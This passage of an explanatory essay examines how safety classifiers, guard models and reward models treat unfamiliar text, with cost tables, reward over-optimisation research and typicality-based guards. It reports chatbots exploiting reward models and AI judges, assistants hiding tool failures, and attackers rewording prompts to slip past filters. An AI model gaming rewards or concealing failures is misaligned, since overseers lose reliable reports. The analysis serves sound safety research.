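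With GPT-4o-mini as the moderator, they report a cost of $38 on about 900 test verdicts, compared with $132 for the best simple confidence threshold and $127 for trusting every verdict. These figures exaggerate the saving because, when a person catches an error, their formula leaves the cost of that error out of the total and then subtracts it as well. The table shows the costs recalculated from their published accuracy figures, counting each remaining error as 1 and assuming that reviewers are always right.

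| Policy | Verdicts reviewed | Errors remaining | Cost if a review costs 0.64 | Cost if a review costs 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust every verdict | 0 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Confidence threshold | 331 | 33 | 245 | 66 |
| Trained selector | 148 | 45 | 140 | 60 |

Bachar and colleagues put the cost of a review at about 0.64 of the cost of an error. At that ratio, the selector saves about 7% compared with no review, while the simple threshold costs more than no review. If reviews cost much less than errors, both methods save more than half. The selector's main advantage over the threshold is that it caught almost as many errors with fewer than half the reviews. Training it took about 3,500 labelled examples, and on a harder set of videos in 12 languages it saved little or nothing for some moderators.

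Because a classifier can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar text, a system can also report a novelty score next to the risk score and follow a rule such as this:

| | Low risk score | High risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Low novelty | Allow | Block |
| High novelty | Send to a person | Send to a person |

The Scots recipe would go to a person who reads Scots, whatever its risk score. A new scam in ordinary prose would probably still get through.

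The amount of human review needed depends on how much traffic counts as novel. If a service receives 100,000 messages a day and sends the most novel 2% to human reviewers, they must read 2,000 messages a day. At two minutes each, that takes 67 hours, or a day's work for about eight people, who between them must know every dialect and language involved. If 5% of those messages are harmful, the reviewers will find 100 harmful ones and clear 1,900 harmless ones, whose writers will have had to wait.

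### What each method can do

| Method | What it corrects | What it needs | Can it separate novelty from danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Overconfidence | Labelled texts like those in use | No, the ranking stays the same |
| Contextual calibration | A general lean towards one verdict | An input with no content | No, the ranking stays the same |
| Base-rate correction | A different share of harm in use | An estimate of that share | No, the ranking stays the same |
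| Severity scores | Confusion between likely harm and serious harm | Severity labels | Only if the labellers understand the unfamiliar text |
| Comparing probabilities under "safe" and "unsafe" | Surprise that affects both equally | A newly trained guard model | Possibly, but not if unsafe examples contain more odd wording |
| Group-wise calibration and multicalibration | Scores that are too high or low for known groups | Labels for each group and a way to recognise it | Partly, for groups that developers have listed |
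| Group-conditional conformal prediction | Unequal error rates between known groups | Hundreds of labels per group | No, but it can show which texts are in doubt |
| Counterfactual training pairs | A reward model's bias for or against a known feature | Rewritten responses | Partly, for features that developers have identified |
| Subtracting surprise from rewards | Rewards lost to unusual wording | The effect of surprise at equal quality | Partly, but it may also reward nonsense |
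| Ranking rewards within a prompt | Shifts between prompts or languages | Several responses to each prompt | No, the order within each prompt stays the same |
| Sending novel texts to people | Reliance on scores for unfamiliar text | A novelty score and reviewers who know the language | Yes, for the texts it sends, because a person judges the harm |

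## Should a safety system treat unfamiliar content as riskier on purpose?

A harm classifier might penalise unfamiliar text by accident, but developers can also add such a penalty deliberately, because classifiers miss kinds of harm that were absent from their training data. Critics reply that most unfamiliar text is harmless and that the mistakes harm the same people every time. Whether the penalty is justified depends largely on whether the system blocks unfamiliar text, lowers its reward or sends it to a person for review.

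### Harm that the training data did not cover

Feng and colleagues measured how often a guard model misses kinds of failure that were not in its training data. With the threshold set to flag 1% of familiar harmless conversations, one guard model caught 91% of familiar harmful conversations, but an average of only 31% across seven unfamiliar kinds of failure. It caught fewer than 1% of the conversations in which an assistant hid a tool's failure or used a tool that did not exist.

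The researchers then added a novelty score to the risk score:

combined score = risk score + λ × novelty score

They chose the largest λ that did not reduce the share of familiar harm caught. Across the seven unfamiliar kinds of failure, the average share caught rose from 31% to 36% with surprise as the novelty score and to 38% with Mahalanobis distance. The averages in the table are higher because they also include familiar harm.

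| Method | Harm caught, familiar and unfamiliar | Harmless Swahili flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| With surprise | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| With Mahalanobis distance and 20 harmless Swahili examples | 44.8% | 7.6% |

The 98.4% came entirely from the deliberate penalty. Without it, the guard model flagged none of the 500 harmless Swahili conversations, so unfamiliarity alone did not push their scores over the threshold. But the test included no harmful Swahili, so the model may have been unable to detect harm in that language at all.

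Adding 20 harmless examples to the novelty detector's reference data removed most of the false positives, but developers can do this only for languages they have noticed. The alternatives to a novelty score also have limits. Training on more varied failures helped the guard model recognise some new kinds of harm but not others. Making a small guard model 20 times larger worked about as well as adding both novelty measures to it.

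### How training finds overrated responses

The case for treating unfamiliar responses cautiously holds even if a reward model has no bias for or against them. Suppose every response to a prompt deserves a reward of 1. The reward model is off by 0.1 in either direction on familiar responses and by 2 in either direction on unfamiliar ones. Both kinds get an average reward of 1, but the highest-scoring responses are unfamiliar ones with a reward of 3, and training pushes the chatbot towards them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the general point that training can concentrate on responses where the reward is much too high, including kinds that were rare or absent in the preference data.

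Researchers call the result reward over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its choices. They then used each smaller model either to train a language model or to pick the best of n responses. As they optimised harder, the responses' scores from the smaller model kept rising, but their scores from the larger model rose and then fell.

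When picking the best of n responses, the large model's score followed the formula

R(d) = d(a − bd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For example, if a is 1 and b is 0.25, the score peaks at 1 when d is 2 and returns to 0 when d is 4. The researchers chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it also predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

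Gao and colleagues think novelty is the main reason true quality falls. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping. Random error alone would make true quality rise more slowly than the reward, but would not make quality fall. They did not test the novelty explanation directly, though larger reward models and more preference data both reduced the problem. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the same rise and fall appears in methods that train a chatbot on preferences without a separate reward model.

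This argument applies only to text selected for its score. An attacker who rewrites a prompt until a filter lets it through is also searching for the filter's errors, so it makes some sense to be suspicious of odd prompts in that case. The argument doesn't apply to people who write in Scots because they speak it, since they aren't choosing their words to get past the filter.

### Two open prices on unfamiliarity

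One remedy is to train several reward models and combine their scores pessimistically. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes two ways to do this. The first uses the lowest reward that any member gives. The second subtracts a penalty for disagreement, which is often larger on unfamiliar responses:

adjusted reward = average − λ × variance

In this hypothetical example, λ is 0.5.

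| Response | Five members' rewards | Average | Lowest | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1.4, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Unfamiliar | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The unfamiliar response has the higher average score but ranks lower under both pessimistic rules. Any λ above about 0.25 reverses the order. If the unfamiliar response is in fact better, the chatbot learns to prefer the worse one.

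Taking the lowest reward from an ensemble protects against an overrated response only if at least one member does not overrate it. Feng and colleagues tried the equivalent for guard models, using the highest risk score from five of them. This caught slightly less unfamiliar harm than a single model did because the five gave such similar scores. Ensembles also need more memory and computing power, so *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) looks for a way to estimate uncertainty with less of both. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) proposes a reward model that predicts a range of possible rewards, from which developers can derive a single adjusted reward.

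The other remedy is the KL penalty for straying from the reference model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how developers apply it token by token. Over a whole response, it adds up to

β × log(probability under the chatbot ÷ probability under the reference model)

With β at 0.1, training subtracts 0.07 from the reward for a response whose probability has risen from 5% to 10%, and 1.15 for one that has risen from one in a million to 10%. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes β as setting the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The penalty depends on the change in probability, so a rare dialect answer incurs none if its probability doesn't change. But training can make an unusual answer common only if its reward is high enough to outweigh the penalty.

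The evidence that this penalty prevents over-optimisation is mixed. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) says the penalty reduces over-optimisation significantly but restricts what the chatbot can learn. Gao and colleagues found that it worked like stopping training early. At any distance from the starting model, true quality was the same with or without the penalty, though they caution that this may depend on their training settings. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tried four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1, and the chatbot exploited the AI judge's errors in much the same way with all of them.

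The penalty can also reduce accuracy. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), raising β to 0.3 cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the harm from a faulty reward but doesn't fix the reward. Some recent large training runs don't use it.

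Whatever their faults, λ and β are numbers that developers choose. Developers can publish them, change them and measure their drawbacks, which is much harder with a novelty effect that nobody intended.

### Guards that define safety as typicality

In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) go further and treat distance from ordinary harmless use as the sign of danger. Their system, T3, learns from about 40,000 harmless texts and no harmful ones. Three language models turn each new text into embeddings. T3 then compares each embedding with those of the harmless examples, measuring, for example, whether it falls inside the region they cover and how densely they surround it. A statistical model turns these measurements into a novelty score.

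The table gives the false-positive rates for two versions of T3, with the threshold set to catch 95% of the harmful texts.

| Test | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Six sets of toxic or hateful text | 2–21% |
| Six sets of attacks and harmful requests | 16–88% |
| Code, cybersecurity, education, human resources and social media | 0.4–15% |
| OR-Bench | 22–25% |

In the tests behind the third row, only the harmful texts came from specialist fields outside T3's reference set. The harmless ones came from the same general pool as T3's training examples, so a detector that flagged everything about code would have got a perfect score on code. The third row therefore isn't good evidence that T3 copes well with those fields. The tests in other languages have the same flaw. One version of T3 had an AUROC of about 0.98 in each of 14 languages, but we can't tell from this how often it would flag a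 harmless message in Hindi.

Another test used WildGuardMix and counted every disguised prompt as harmful, including the many that the dataset labels harmless. T3 therefore got credit for flagging prompts that were strange but harmless.

OR-Bench is a fairer test because its harmful and harmless prompts came from the same benchmark, and T3 had learned from 3,500 of the harmless ones. T3 still flagged 22–25% of the other harmless prompts, compared with 15% for a small Llama Guard model. When Ganguly and colleagues tested T3 on preferred and rejected responses from a single dataset, it did no better than chance, which they attribute to profanity in many of the preferred responses. Both results suggest that T3 works best when harmful and harmless texts come from different sources.

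The test of *SelfGuard*, which also learns from harmless examples, had a better design. The researchers trained it on harmless examples from one dataset and tested it on those from another. It still detected attacks, but how well it did so depended on the training dataset.

Typicality is a good criterion for a service with a narrow purpose. Nearly every method that Ganguly and colleagues tried could distinguish mathematics from cooking or philosophy. A mathematics tutor can reasonably decline a question about cooking without classifying it as dangerous.

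Even ordinary English from real users can differ from a reference set. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested a detector that compares a chatbot's internal response to a prompt with its responses to 1,600 reference prompts, half of them harmless. They set its threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated collection that T3 also learned from. At that threshold, the detector flagged 12–27% of harmless prompts from real chatbot users, depending on the chatbot. Setting the threshold on real users' prompts instead brought the rate closer to 5%, but the detector then missed a large share of some kinds of attack.

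### Who pays for a blended score

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 harmless conversations in Swahili and 100 conversations with failures nobody foresaw. At the rates Feng and colleagues measured, the guard model alone catches 31 of the failures. With Mahalanobis distance added to its score, it catches 38 but also flags 984 of the Swahili conversations.

These errors repeatedly affect the same people. If a system wrongly flags a random 1% of harmless messages, someone who sends 20 harmless messages has an 18% chance of at least one false flag. At a false-flag rate of 98.4%, a Swahili speaker would have nearly all 20 flagged, and rewording them in Swahili probably wouldn't help.

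A score that combines risk and novelty also hides the reason for a decision. A score of 0.8 could be 0.7 for risk and 0.1 for novelty, or the reverse, and neither a writer who appeals nor an auditor can tell which. A message flagged mostly for risk needs a reviewer who can judge the danger, while one flagged mostly for novelty needs a reviewer who reads the language. Yang and colleagues separate risk from novelty in AdaptiveGuard, where a well-known attack counts as familiar because it is close to the unsafe training examples, and a strange prompt is labeled "unfamiliar" instead of "unsafe".

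### When review is worth its cost

Suppose wrongly allowing a harmful message costs 99, wrongly blocking a harmless one costs 1, and a review by a person who never makes mistakes costs 0.2. If p is the probability that the message is harmful, the expected costs are

- allow: 99p
- block: 1 − p
- review: 0.2

| Probability of harm | Allow | Block | Review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.20 | Allow |
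| 1% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.20 | Review |
| 10% | 9.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 | Review |
| 90% | 89.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | Block |

When the probability of harm is 1%, allowing and blocking a message have the same expected loss, and review has about a fifth as much. At 0.02%, review has ten times the expected loss of allowing the message, however unfamiliar it looks. Review has the lowest expected loss when the probability of harm is between about 0.2% and 80%. If the loss from each review is 0.5 instead of 0.2, that range shrinks to between about 0.5% and 50%. If the loss is 1 or more, review is never worth doing.

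Real reviewers make mistakes. If they miss a share m of harmful messages and block a share f of harmless ones, review costs

0.2 + 99pm + (1 − p)f

With both error rates at 10%, review has an expected loss of 0.40 at a 1% risk and is still the best choice. At a 10% risk, its expected loss is 1.28, which is higher than that of blocking, because each harmful message that reviewers miss adds so much loss. Review is now the best choice only when the risk is between about 0.3% and 6.5%. A reviewer who cannot read the language and guesses at random has error rates of 50%. At a 1% risk, that review has an expected loss of 1.19, which is worse than allowing or blocking everything.

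Novelty matters in these formulas only if it changes the probability of harm, the cost of a mistake or the reliability of the review. But it does make reviewing a few messages first more useful. Suppose 1,000 similar messages arrive in an unfamiliar form. They have a 98% chance of being in a harmless dialect, with a 0.02% risk per message, and a 2% chance of belonging to a new scam, with a 50% risk per message. The average risk is about 1%, so reviewing all of them, at a cost of 200, is much better than allowing or blocking them all.

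Reviewing just 20 of the messages costs 4 and almost certainly shows whether they are in a dialect or are a scam. The company can then allow the rest if they are in a dialect or review them if they are a scam, for an expected total cost of about 27. This only works if the system reports novelty separately and groups similar messages together. Otherwise, the company doesn't know which 20 to read or which of the remaining messages the answer applies to.

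### How far a separate novelty signal helps

A separate signal for unfamiliarity resolves the complaint about hidden reasons and makes it possible to correct mistakes about harmless content, as the 20 Swahili examples did. It only partly resolves the complaint about who bears the burden, because speakers of unfamiliar dialects still wait longer and strangers read more of their messages. The company may have no competent reviewer for the smallest languages, which are often the ones where the classifier most needs help.

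People sometimes can't review content quickly enough. T3 can check a chatbot's response every 20 tokens while the chatbot is writing it, which is faster than any person could, and this added about 6% to the running time in a test with 5,000 prompts. People also can't read every response that a reward model scores during training, so developers use automatic penalties there. Developers can still periodically collect new human comparisons and retrain the reward model on the chatbot's newer responses. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting training into k such rounds raises final quality by an amount proportional to the logarithm of k, if each round behaves like the first.

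If a system can't send a message for review, it must either allow or block it, and the risk at which it should start blocking depends on the stakes. If missing a harmful message is 99 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, that threshold is 1%, so the system should allow an unfamiliar message with a 0.02% chance of being harmful. If missing the harm is 9,999 times as bad, as it might be for help towards a biological weapon, the threshold falls to 0.01% and the system should block the same message. Deliberate caution is therefore easier to defend in a narrow filter for catastrophic harm than in a general filter for rudeness, where it would mostly block people for how they write.
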